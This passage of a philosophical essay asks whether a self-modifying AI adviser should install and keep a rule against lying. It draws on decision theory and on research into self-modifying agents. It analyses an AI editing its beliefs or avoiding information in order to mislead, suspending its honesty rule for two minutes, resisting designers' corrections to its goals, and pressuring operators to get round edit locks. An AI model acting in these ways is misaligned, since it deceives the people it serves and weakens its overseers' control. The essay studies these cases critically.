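The case is less clear if the adviser edits itself for some other purpose. Suppose it makes itself more optimistic about all illnesses because this helps it work, and foresees that it will mislead some patients. It doesn't intend to deceive them, so it is probably reckless rather than deceptive, but it is still responsible for the harm.

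The adviser could do something similar without any unusual powers. It could leave the woman's latest scan unopened so that it can truthfully tell her it has seen no sign of the cancer spreading. A rule that forbids only saying what it believes to be false would permit both the edit and the unopened scan. To protect her, the rule would also have to forbid the adviser from changing its beliefs or avoiding information in order to mislead her.

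## Once the rule is installed, is it right to obey it, and will it last?

Suppose the adviser was right to install a rule against lying and against changing its own beliefs to mislead people. The man in hospital then asks about his brother. The adviser can see that a lie would do 5 units more good than the truth, even after allowing for its own errors and the chance that he finds out. The reasons for installing the rule don't settle whether it is right to obey it now. The adviser may also still be able to remove the rule.

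### Can an act inherit its rightness?

According to Parfit, it could be right to become an agent that never lies, yet wrong to tell the truth on some occasions. He thinks acts can't inherit rightness or rationality from the dispositions behind them, and he gives a counterexample to each of several principles that imply they can.

According to the principle Parfit calls G1, if it is rational to give oneself a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it can't be irrational. His counterexample is Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber hears a man phoning the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away, and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe within five minutes. If the man opens it, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may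 kill a child to prove he is serious. So the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and tells the robber that he loves his children and would like him to kill them. The robber can no longer get anything by threatening him and may as well run. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is still there, but what the man does while drugged is still irrational.

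A defender of G1 could reply that the drugged man isn't acting for reasons, whereas the adviser is. Parfit's next case, My Slavery, involves no drug. Two people live on a desert island, and each can read the other's dispositions. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and has made himself a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He enslaves the other man by threatening to set off the bomb. The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer and making himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, since nobody gains by threatening a person like that. The change is slightly risky but will almost certainly free him, so it is rational. By bad luck, the bomber then forgets for a moment that the other man has changed, and demands a coconut. The other man knows that refusing will kill them both, but he acts on his new belief and refuses.

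Parfit thinks it is irrational to die for a coconut, even if it was rational to acquire the belief that leads someone to do so. He therefore rejects G2, the principle that if it is rational to make oneself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational. He also denies that a theory can support a belief by implying that people should adopt it. If the theory is true, a belief that contradicts it is false, and if the theory is false, it can't support anything. So if consequentialism implies that the adviser should believe that lying is wrong in itself, that isn't evidence that the belief is true.

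G4, the moral version of G1, says that if someone ought to acquire a motive, and it would be wrong for him to lose it, then he can't be acting wrongly in acting on it. Parfit's counterexample is My Moral Corruption, in which an enemy threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed doing something obscene. The enemy will later threaten to release the film, which would ruin the man's career, unless the man helps with some minor crimes. The man knows he will give in, because he is only about as good as most people. He could free himself by giving up his career, but then the enemy would kill the children. So he ought to let the enemy make the film, and it would be wrong for him to escape the blackmail. But he acts wrongly when he helps with a crime merely to save his career. Parfit expects most people who reject consequentialism to agree.

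These acts can be ordinary. Parfit also describes a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is that her books be good. She sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed, which she believes is worse for her and therefore irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would go worse overall. She concludes that her acts are irrational but that she is not.

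The counterexamples seem to succeed against principles that allow no exceptions, but they don't rule out that an act is sometimes right because it carries out a good policy. The blackmailed man's crimes do nothing to keep his children safe, since if he refuses, the enemy will ruin his career but won't harm them. By contrast, when someone keeps a promise, the other person may have relied on them to keep it.

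### Carrying out a plan

Gauthier, whose constrained maximizers keep their agreements even when they could gain by cheating, held that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it. Edward McClennen defended a related view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Suppose the best plan a woman could adopt in the morning is one she will want to abandon in the afternoon. A myopic chooser adopts the plan and then abandons it. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and settles for a worse plan that she will want to complete. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and completes it because she adopted it. A resolute chooser stranded in Parfit's desert would get her lift and pay for it. McClennen thought it strange to call her irrational when she does better by her own standards than the other two.

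The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is a good test of this view. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin makes people painfully ill for a day but does no lasting harm. The billionaire can detect intentions, and he pays in the morning, whether or not the person goes on to drink. By the afternoon, the person no longer has any reason to drink, and someone who foresees this at midnight can hardly intend to. Kavka concluded that people can't form intentions at will, because they need a reason to do the thing itself, not just a reward for intending it.

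A resolute chooser drinks the toxin and is a million dollars richer. On Parfit's view, it would be rational to take a pill that made one drink it, but the drinking would still be irrational. Kavka's rules exclude tricks like hypnosis and would presumably exclude self-editing too. Even if the billionaire allowed self-editing, installing the instruction "drink tomorrow" would not be enough, because an agent that expected to delete the instruction as soon as it was paid would not really intend to drink.

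Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence (1978) make resolute choice look much less attractive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an enemy will attack a country and kill 10 million people. If the country sincerely intends to retaliate, that chance falls to 1%. Retaliating would kill 10 million innocent people on the other side. Expected deaths still fall from 1 million to 200,000, so it seems right to form the intention. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating kills 10 million people for nothing. Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. He also thought that a rational and good person might be unable to form such an intention without first corrupting himself.

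In 1984, Gauthier accepted that it could be rational to carry out a threat that had failed. He abandoned this view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), arguing that people should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. The toxin drinker passes this test, since a day's illness and a million dollars is better than neither. The retaliating country and the man who dies for a coconut fail it. These results are sensible, but if the bomber can see that the other man would give in to an actual threat, the bomber has no reason to stop threatening him, and the man remains a slave.

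Under the revised test, the adviser should usually obey its rule. If clients' trust in the rule is worth 300 units over 1,000 consultations, and the five forgone lies would have been worth 25, obeying the rule leaves clients 275 units better off than if the adviser had never adopted it. But if a murderer asked where his victim was and the truth would do 400 units of harm, obeying would leave them worse off. The test fits common opinion about honesty quite well, but it is hard to defend to a consequentialist, who will ask why benefits clients have already received, which a secret lie can't take away, are a reason to forgo 5 more units now.

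### Judging the procedure instead of the act

Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares set out in 2017, the stranded man should pay the driver once he is home. The theory treats a decision as the output of a function, a fixed procedure that turns information into choices. The same function may run in several places, such as in copies of the agent or in the mind of someone who is accurately predicting it, and the agent should choose whichever output would have the best results across all of them. If the man's procedure didn't produce the choice to pay, the driver would have foreseen that and left him in the desert. Causal decision theory, a more standard view, counts only what the act itself brings about, so it gives him no reason to pay once he is home.

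Under functional decision theory, telling the truth may be right because it is the adviser's best output, without inheriting its rightness from a rule. But that depends on how people come to trust the adviser. If the man in hospital can predict what the adviser would say in such a case, he won't believe an adviser whose procedure is to lie to him. If he trusts all advisers out of habit, the procedure affects only what he and the clients of any copies hear. Lying may then be the best output, provided the risk of discovery across all the copies is small enough. So the theory gives honesty extra support only where being predicted to be honest leads to better results.

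*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the closely related updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. In an example known as counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 100 × 1/2 − 10 × 1/2 = $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, but an updateless agent still pays because it would have wanted to commit to paying before the toss.

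On Parfit's view, it could be rational to turn oneself into an agent that pays, but paying would still be irrational. The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate the act from the agent's present position or from an earlier one, not because either has overlooked any consequences. The reasoning that supports paying also supports carrying out costly threats. Demski and colleagues observe that agents who follow the usual decision theories can't credibly threaten mutual destruction, because they wouldn't retaliate once deterrence had failed. Anyone who thinks that retaliation would be monstrous has good reason to doubt that an act is right just because it belongs to the best policy. The argument for telling a sick man the truth has the same form, though its conclusion is much easier to accept.

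### Unconditional is not irrevocable

For a human being, it may not matter much which side of this argument is right. Clare can't stop loving her child for just an afternoon. If she could stop at all, it would probably be permanent, which is why it would be wrong for her to try.

Unlike Clare, the adviser could suspend its rule for two minutes, lie to the man, and put the rule back. If nobody can detect the suspension, the rule still does all its good for the other clients. On Parfit's view, both the lie and the edit that allows it would then be right. The adviser could no longer excuse its honesty as blameless wrongdoing, because that excuse requires that removing the motive would be wrong, and removing it for two minutes would not be wrong.

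An adviser that reasoned like this would suspend its rule whenever a lie seemed useful enough, so it would still be deciding case by case, with one extra step before each lie. A rule is unconditional if it contains no exceptions, and irrevocable if the agent can't remove it. "Never lie" can be unconditional without being irrevocable, and an unconditional rule about speech doesn't cover when to edit that rule. If the adviser still judges edits by their consequences, its honesty is secure only while its calculations favor keeping the rule.

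### Would an agent want to change its goals?

Computer scientists have also studied whether agents that can rewrite themselves will keep their goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will generally try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions pursue it too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when agents will do this.

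In their model, an agent chooses two things at every step: an act in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. It then receives an observation. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later scores count for less. The agent can adopt almost any policy at any time.

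How an agent uses the power to rewrite itself depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. If it judges the future by whatever goals it will have then, it will use the bug and stop caring about chess. An agent that doesn't realise its edits will affect its later behaviour is indifferent to them and may ruin itself by accident. An agent that both foresees the effects of its edits and judges them by its present goals will leave the bug alone, because its later self would play worse chess. Such an agent may still edit itself, for example to run faster, but Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it goes on to use will choose equally well by its original goals.

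The theorem applies to goals, not rules. If the adviser's only goal is its clients' welfare, it will keep that goal, but it will keep the rule "never lie" only as long as no other policy would serve its clients better.

The model also leaves out the main reason for installing such a rule, which is to gain the trust of clients who can see it. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's self-modifications affect its observations only through what the modified agent then does. They call this mainly a technical assumption, but it means that nobody in the model can read the agent's code and respond to it. In the earlier formula V(R) = A(R) + D(R), it removes the part of D(R) that comes from clients' being able to see the rule. An adviser in this model could gain a good reputation by telling the truth, but it would gain nothing more from being *unable* to lie, and it would have no reason to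 give up a lie that was certain to stay secret. The theorem therefore helps show whether an agent's goals will last, but not whether honesty is worth installing for the sake of trust.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with stable goals will resist its designers even if they got the original goals wrong and want to change them. An adviser might defend a badly worded rule about honesty as firmly as a good one.

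### What small mistakes can do

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the best choice available. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this assumption. They consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best possible expected value by a small amount ε, measured from the start. After n steps, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as high as

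ε/γⁿ,

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything it could have achieved. If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, and the agent could have lost all of it after 66 steps. With γ = 0.99, this would take more than 900 steps.

The loss can grow so quickly because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, it counts losing all 10 units at step 66 as a loss of only about 0.01, so an agent with a margin of error that large might make an edit that leads to the full loss. An agent that cares more about the distant future is less exposed to this danger.

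Mistakes in an agent's goals, beliefs or patience are less serious than mistakes in how it chooses. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, then with γ = 0.9 it loses at most 0.2 of the possible 10 units, and the loss doesn't grow over time. Tětek and colleagues find that self-modification doesn't worsen mistaken beliefs or excessive impatience either. An agent with slightly wrong goals has no wish to make them more wrong, but one that chooses carelessly may give its successor a worse way of choosing.

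These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline like this, and they assume that no human steps in to correct the agent. But the worst cases give the adviser a reason to let someone else check its edits, even if it is confident that it wants to stay honest. In Tětek and colleagues' model, as in Everitt and colleagues', nobody can respond to the edits.

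### Agents with no wish to edit themselves

Demski and colleagues' model does allow for other people's predictions. They ask which properties "tile", meaning that an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

An adviser that follows a more ordinary decision theory would want to lock in a rule against lying before any clients arrive, because clients who foresee its honesty will trust it. Once the man in hospital has trusted it, the adviser has secured that benefit and would like to unlock the rule. Its earlier and later selves disagree, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. An updateless adviser would choose its answer to the man as part of a policy for all its consultations, and would go on judging that policy from the same starting point. If honesty gained 300 units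 through trust and lost 25 through forgone lies, the updateless adviser would still judge it worthwhile when answering the man.

Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. For instance, a robot could pretend to rewire itself and then act exactly as if it had. If results depend only on how an agent would behave, the two policies are equally good.

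The condition about outward behaviour is a fairness assumption, less restrictive than the one Everitt and colleagues make. It allows clients to respond to what the adviser would do in situations that never arise, so the model can include trust, but it doesn't allow them to respond to how the adviser thinks. The assumption fails if some clients avoid an adviser that never lies but believes that useful lies are right. The adviser might then have good reason to edit its beliefs.

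Choosing a whole policy in one enormous calculation is also unrealistic. A simpler kind of updateless agent chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. Demski and colleagues rule out such failures by assumption, and then show that the simpler agent doesn't prefer to modify itself either. In the most realistic version, the agent needs to know only how its later self will decide, not what it will do. But each edit can change only one response, and the agent must be unrealistically good at estimating the value of choices it hasn't yet made. Demski and colleagues describe these results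 as mathematical sketches.

Another weakness of updateless agents is that they judge by their earliest beliefs, which may be terrible in a real agent because it hasn't had time to think. This matters for a rule that is supposed to last. Demski and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, using a version of Omega's game in which the coin is biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega bases its payment on what the agent would do *after seeing those tosses*, the agent should learn from them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. By analogy, the adviser can learn from experience as long as its clients' predictions take the same experience into account. It is not yet clear how to build an agent that does this with the conclusions of its own reasoning.

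### Making edits impossible, slow or unwanted

Most agents don't decide in an updateless way, and clients might not believe an adviser that said it did. The adviser could instead remove its ability to edit the rule, but this would make the rule irrevocable only if the adviser also closed the indirect routes. Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent might change itself by influencing its operators, exploiting bugs, or shaping the development of a later system. An adviser that can't edit its own code might still persuade an engineer to do it, or build an assistant that lies on its behalf. If the rule turned out to be harmful, as it did when a government demanded the names of clients in a banned party, the adviser would know what was wrong but be unable to fix it.

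Penalizing edits is less drastic, but it is hard to set the right penalty. A fixed penalty of 50 units would stop the adviser from suspending its rule to tell a single lie worth 5, but not from making a permanent edit that gained 25 units in every 1,000 consultations, because those gains would exceed the penalty within a few years of steady work.

Delaying edits to the rule seems better than putting a price on them. Suppose each edit takes effect only after 30 days, and clients receive notice of it. The man in hospital needs an answer today, so the adviser can't suspend its rule for his sake. But if the rule is doing lasting harm, the adviser can still change it, and clients who dislike the change can leave. The notice has to come from something the adviser doesn't control, since an adviser that could secretly switch off the delay would be no more trustworthy than before.

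Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* takes a similar approach to an AI company's promises to its models. The draft separates firmer commitments from weaker ones and says what it would take to change the parts that can change. Its drafters explain that they can't be confident they will never regret a specific commitment, but that going back on one would set a damaging precedent in the area where they want more trust. An adviser choosing its rule faces the same difficulty, and would do well to say at the outset how the rule can change.

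The remaining possibility is that the adviser wants honesty for its own sake. If Everitt and colleagues are right, it would then have a reason to protect its honesty from later edits, since those edits would lead to lies it now wants to avoid. But it matters what exactly the adviser wants. Parfit discusses Cardinal Newman's view that the "extremest agony" of all mankind would be less bad than one venial sin. Even this view, treated as a form of consequentialism, would permit one sin to prevent two. Likewise, an adviser that wanted above all to minimise its own lies might lie today to stop someone from reprogramming it to lie tomorrow.

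An adviser that wanted only to avoid lying *now* would have the opposite problem. It would never tell that lie, but it might edit itself so that it would lie tomorrow, because editing isn't lying. To last, its honesty must cover both what it says now and any edit that would free it to deceive people later. It might have to refuse such edits as unconditionally as it refuses lies, even when making one edit would prevent several others.

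A consequentialist adviser also needs a reason to acquire this desire. As with a rule, the adviser would gain extra trust only if clients could see that it had changed.

### Promises that must survive growth

*Honorable AI*, a post about reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, relies on unconditional honesty for a much more ambitious commitment. It proposes finding an AI of roughly human intelligence that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. People would offer to free it if it promised to prevent anyone from building other advanced AI for 1,000 years, and then to leave humanity half the universe. The AI would probably have to become far more intelligent to do this, so its promise would have to survive enormous changes to the AI itself.

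The post's argument starts with an agent that never lies, can change itself so that it will do a particular thing, and can tell whether the change has worked. When people ask whether it will keep the bargain, it can't falsely say yes. If it prefers the bargain to staying confined, it has a reason to change itself so that it will keep the bargain, and then to say yes truthfully. Its rule against lying therefore gives it a reason to bind its future conduct. The same agent could win Kavka's million dollars, if the billionaire permitted editing, by changing itself so that it would drink the toxin.

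*Honorable AI* says this ability could be dangerous to its owner, because a kidnapper could point a gun at such an agent and demand that it promise him half its income for life. The post suggests that an agent should ask what policy it would have wanted to announce beforehand, which would lead it to reject unfair deals even when accepting would be better at the time. An agent that does this is a kind of threat-ignorer, so it is exposed to the bad luck in My Slavery. The post adds that lasting commitment is harder than honesty, because an agent can sincerely intend to keep a promise and still be wrong about what it will do after a million years of learning.

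*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an article on the If Anyone Builds It website by writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people should not accept such bargains. Its main objection is that even if an AI really can bind itself, people could not distinguish it from one that was lying, deluded or mistaken about its future self. The article compares this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so the buyer should pay only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. If three out of four salesmen are honest and nobody can tell which, the buyer should not buy, and the honest salesmen lose their sales too. The buyer also can't rely on inspection tools that the salesman supplies, and people likewise can't rely on tests that an AI offers, since a clever AI could offer ones it knew how to pass.

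If Anyone Builds It adds that a weaker AI may be unable to bind the stronger one it becomes. Few adults feel obliged to keep a promise they made at age four, but this comparison is weaker for an agent that controls its own growth. A four-year-old doesn't choose what sort of adult to become, whereas an agent that cares about its promises can try to grow only in ways that preserve them, as Everitt and colleagues' theorem suggests it would. Tětek and colleagues' result shows how small errors in the agent's choices might still make it fail. A more knowledgeable agent might also find that an old promise requires something terrible, and decide that it had never understood what it was agreeing to.

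The objection about verification is harder to answer, because people can't yet understand an AI's internal workings well enough to know what it would do after becoming much more intelligent.

The man in hospital needs far less than this. If he can see that the adviser's rule forbids lying, that edits to the rule take 30 days, and that none is pending, he can rely on the adviser's honesty today without knowing what it will be like next year.

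## Would openly declared exceptions do better?

A rule that clients can read may still contain exceptions. The adviser could announce, "I never lie, except to save a life", and its clients could rely on its word about everything else. Unlike an adviser with a hidden override, it would not mislead any of the 1,000 clients about its honesty, and those who disliked the exception could object or go elsewhere.

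But the adviser still has to decide when the exception applies, and might decide badly. Consequentialists have described several kinds of agent that normally follow rules but can depart from them. The agents differ mainly in what triggers the departure.

### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) imagines crossing the Berlin Wall with a young woman hidden in his luggage. If the East German police catch her, they will press her for information about her father, who has already escaped. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, Hare is sure that he ought to lie. He also feels guilty, and thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

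He explains this by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow principles such as "don't lie", which their upbringing has built into their characters. These principles have to be simple enough to learn and apply to new situations. They also have to be firm, because people under stress easily "cook" their reasoning and persuade themselves that a convenient lie does others very little harm. Hare won't call them rules of thumb, since an engineer who breaks a rule of thumb feels no guilt. At the critical level, a person considers the case in as much detail as it needs and looks for a judgement they could accept from the position of everyone affected. Hare thinks this leads to the same judgements that an act-utilitarian would make.

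The best principles to teach may not be the ones that would do most good if people followed them perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of a principle that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. It might have better results than a flat ban if people applied it correctly, but worse results if people actually accepted it, because would-be seducers who are good at rationalising could convince themselves that almost any marriage was failing.

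According to the encyclopedia article *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare thought people should move to the critical level when their principles conflict, or when something highly unusual about a case makes them doubt that the principles fit it. These conditions don't restrain an agent much. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that intuitive principles conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would need critical thinking very often. In the adviser's work, "don't lie" conflicts with "don't harm the patient" almost whenever the news is bad. Hare himself says that if we can ask whether a principle suits a case of conflict, we can ask the same about any other case.

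Bernard Williams doubted that one person could think at both levels. He argued that someone who sees a lie as shameful can't also see that shame as a mere device for producing good results. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, victory and the principles of war all at once. A self-editing adviser might not need to do both kinds of thinking at once. It could do its critical thinking between consultations and then follow the principles it had chosen. That would prevent much of the "cooking" of arguments to suit oneself, but the adviser could not respond to a case its principles didn't cover.

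### Rules that resist calculation

Railton (1984) describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to living the life that would have the best results but doesn't insist on any particular way of making decisions. They may avoid thinking about consequences when doing so would get in the way, just as a tightrope walker avoids thinking about the value of concentration.

Railton's example is Juan, who does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her and not because he has calculated that this is best. But he would try to live differently if he came to think his life was morally indefensible. The couple work in different places and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well. Railton judges, as Parfit does of Clare, that the act is wrong but that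 Juan may be right to keep the devotion behind it, because without it he might become cynical and do less good.

Railton says more than Parfit about what would make such a person change. Juan asks whether he can defend a life that includes such trips, not whether each trip is for the best. An adviser like Juan would tell the man in hospital the truth, knowing that a lie would be better, and would reconsider its rule only if the rule seemed to be doing harm across its consultations as a whole. It could still lie to a murderer if it had prepared for such a case. Railton recommends developing dispositions to act quickly in obvious emergencies, and accepts that they will sometimes lead to mistakes.

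In 1986, Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan defended "restrictive consequentialism", the view that a consequentialist should sometimes restrict their own calculating, because some benefits disappear when the agent calculates about them. Trust seems to be one of these benefits. If the man in hospital knows that the adviser is working out whether to tell him the truth, he can't feel secure, even if it then decides to be honest. To make him feel secure, the adviser would have to give up lying and also stop weighing whether to lie. Any exceptions would then have to depend on something it could recognise without weighing outcomes, such as a threat of violence.

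### A clause for disasters

Railton thinks that following a good rule can be wrong. Hooker disagrees, because rule consequentialism counts an act as right if it conforms to the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes a strict early version from George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind determines the rule, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". Hooker's code forbids lying, stealing and harming others, but it also includes a rule about preventing disasters that overrides the others.

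Hooker has familiar reasons for keeping calculation out of ordinary cases, including the need for mutual trust. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he adds that most people believe that the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country, which suggests that attempts at impartial calculation regularly go wrong.

Under Hooker's code, the adviser should probably tell the man in hospital the truth, because a setback in his recovery is bad but not a disaster. Telling him would be right, rather than blameless wrongdoing. Lying to a murderer to save his victim would also be right, if one death counts as a disaster.

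That "if" is a problem. People should clearly keep a promise when breaking it would prevent only a tiny harm, and break it when keeping it would cause a catastrophe. In between, there is either a sharp cut-off that nobody can locate or a range of cases where it is indeterminate what they should do. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, considers whether the disaster clause is vague in this way and whether that matters. *Rule consequentialism and disasters* answers that every plausible moral theory needs something like this clause, so any vagueness is a problem for all of them.

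This is a reasonable defence of a moral theory, but it is less reassuring for an agent choosing a rule, because a vague exception can grow. Suppose the adviser declares that it will lie only to prevent harms of about 100 units, and then accepts any new case that is at most 10% less serious than the last one it accepted. After seven steps, it could be lying to prevent harms of 48 units, and after 22 steps, harms of just under 10, roughly what the man in hospital stands to lose. No single step would look like a change of policy. The adviser could prevent this by comparing every new case with its original examples, and by publishing those examples so that clients could do the same.

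### Being honest about when one would lie

Yudkowsky proposed a different kind of safeguard in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). He habitually followed a rule against saying anything literally false, which he calls the wizard's code after a novel by Ursula Le Guin. He never recommended it to others, because it demands quick verbal skill. Even "How are you?" is hard to answer for someone who feels terrible and may not say "Fine". *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply to the essay, adds that words are so ambiguous that avoiding literal falsehood may do less to keep a speaker's thinking clear than Yudkowsky hopes.

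Yudkowsky's main difficulty with the code was that he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in his attic. Since he would break an absolute rule in that case, he wanted a rule that he could actually keep. His proposal has two parts:

- Be at least as honest as an unusually honest person would be.
- When someone asks in what circumstances you would lie, give them an accurate picture, and never lie about that.

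Suppose a friend asks Yudkowsky what he did last night, and he replies that he stayed at home. The friend can rule out a trip to the cinema, because Yudkowsky wouldn't lie about that. The friend can also rule out a secret date, because Yudkowsky would have said that he couldn't tell them where he was. But the friend learns nothing about whether he was hiding a fugitive from an unjust law, because Yudkowsky has told people he would lie about that. This declared exception doesn't make his answer any less reliable on the other points.

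Under the proposal, a lie isn't acceptable merely because the speaker would admit to the policy behind it. Yudkowsky says people should also be willing to defend each exception publicly, even to someone who has never heard of meta-honesty. This requirement is close to Sissela Bok's test for particular lies, and the adviser would have the same trouble meeting it in the case of the woman who has cancer.

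Questions about when someone would lie can also be used to extract facts. People would rarely ask "Would you lie about having robbed a bank?" unless they suspected a robbery. Yudkowsky proposes refusing such questions consistently, whether or not there is anything to hide, so that a refusal reveals nothing. A navy can do this by never saying which submarines carry nuclear weapons, but a person can't do it for every subject, because anyone who might one day hide a fugitive would have to refuse ever to say what they did last night. Yudkowsky therefore relies on it mainly for questions about honesty itself, which are rare. A speaker who feels under pressure can announce that they "irrevocably worry" about the conversation, and if the questioner keeps pressing, the speaker may lie.

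If a client asked a meta-honest adviser at their first meeting whether it would ever lie to a patient about a death, the adviser would say yes and explain when. But if the man in hospital asked, "Would you lie to me if my brother were dead?", the adviser would have to reply that it never answers that question at the bedside, and give the same reply to patients whose brothers were alive.

Another drawback of refusing to answer is that it may protect an adviser's own sense of integrity more than its clients' feelings. Yudkowsky cites seven experiments with 3,883 people in which speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a well-meant lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. But a refusal at least tells the client that there is something they don't know.

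### The murderer at the door

The difference between these policies is easiest to see in Kant's case of a murderer who comes to a house and asks whether his intended victim is inside. LessWrong's *Meta-Honesty*, a short entry on Yudkowsky's idea, uses the same case as its example of an exception a person might announce. Suppose this happens at 100 houses, and the intended victim is home at 20 of them.

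Under an absolute rule against lying, the 20 householders who are hiding someone can't say no. They can admit it, refuse to answer, or say something true but misleading if the rule allows that. If they refuse while the other 80 truthfully say no, each refusal reveals that someone is hiding in that house.

With a declared exception for murderers, all 100 householders say no. A murderer who hasn't heard of the exception may believe the answer and leave. One who has heard of it learns nothing from the answer, so he still thinks there is a 20% chance that his victim is inside.

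If all 100 refuse to answer, he is again left with 20%. But this depends on the innocent householders refusing too, and most would find it more natural to say no. If only 8 of the 80 refuse, there will be 28 refusals, and the victim will be inside 20 of those houses, or 71%. A lie needs less cooperation, because the householders with nothing to hide only have to tell the truth.

So an informed murderer learns no more from a declared exception than from a consistent refusal, and an uninformed one may be fooled. The declaration also helps the victim, who can tell in advance which householders will lie for him. It does little harm because murderers seldom study householders' ethical commitments. Yudkowsky imagines a Gestapo officer who has read his essay and questions him about it at gunpoint, then orders a search of the attic. He accepts that his code may fail against such a person because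 he doesn't expect anyone ever to meet one.

### What the declaration costs

Declaring exceptions works less well for the adviser, because the people it might lie to are the clients who have read its policy. If it declares an exception for deaths in the family, its good news will barely reassure anyone waiting to hear about a relative, as with the case-by-case adviser whose policy patients knew. The lie might still comfort patients who had forgotten the exception, but then declaring the exception would have done little to give them a choice.

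Consistently refusing to answer would avoid the lie, but it would also withhold reassurance from patients whose relatives survived. Suppose 100 patients ask about relatives after a crash, 80 of the relatives survived, prompt good news is worth 4 units to a patient, and prompt bad news does 10 units of harm. Telling everyone the truth would do 320 units of good and 200 of harm, so refusing to tell anyone until they have recovered would leave the patients 120 units worse off overall. If only 50 of the relatives survived, the truth would do 200 units of good and 500 of harm, and refusing would be better by 300. Refusal is therefore most useful when bad news is common or good news can wait.

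Declaring an exception might also weaken the rule in other cases. Yudkowsky observes that people tend to disregard any rule that isn't labelled absolute, so they recite "Don't kill" as if it had no exceptions and avoid discussing soldiers. He worries that "Don't lie" is even easier to weaken, because most people already treat it as flexible. An agent that reliably executes its own rules shouldn't have this problem, since a rule with one precise exception can bind it as firmly as a rule with none. But clients who hear it say "I never lie, except..." may still trust it less about everything.

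Exceptions also give other people something to exploit. Someone who wants the adviser to mislead a third person only has to convince it that a life is at stake, whereas no false story would make an adviser without exceptions lie. A violent husband looking for his wife might say that she is suicidal, and ask the adviser to tell her that he has left the country so that she will come home. Suppose the adviser hears 100 invented emergencies for every real one, and sees through 95 of the invented ones. It would then tell six lies under its exception, and five of them would serve a deceiver. The exception might still be worth having if the sixth lie saved a life and the other five did little damage, but the husband's case shows that they might do a great deal.

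### Honesty limited by scope

A declared exception is easier to abuse when people have to judge what is at stake in order to apply it. Some recent proposals avoid this by specifying in advance which statements must be honest. These proposals concern what AI companies tell their own AI systems. The systems have little reason to believe what they are told, because researchers routinely test them with invented scenarios.

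In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that a company choose a phrase, or "honesty string", and commit to never deceiving a system when that phrase is present, except in the text used for the system's initial training. The company would block outside users from typing the phrase and would never mislead a system about which phrase is the real one. Researchers could still test systems with false scenarios as long as they left the phrase out.

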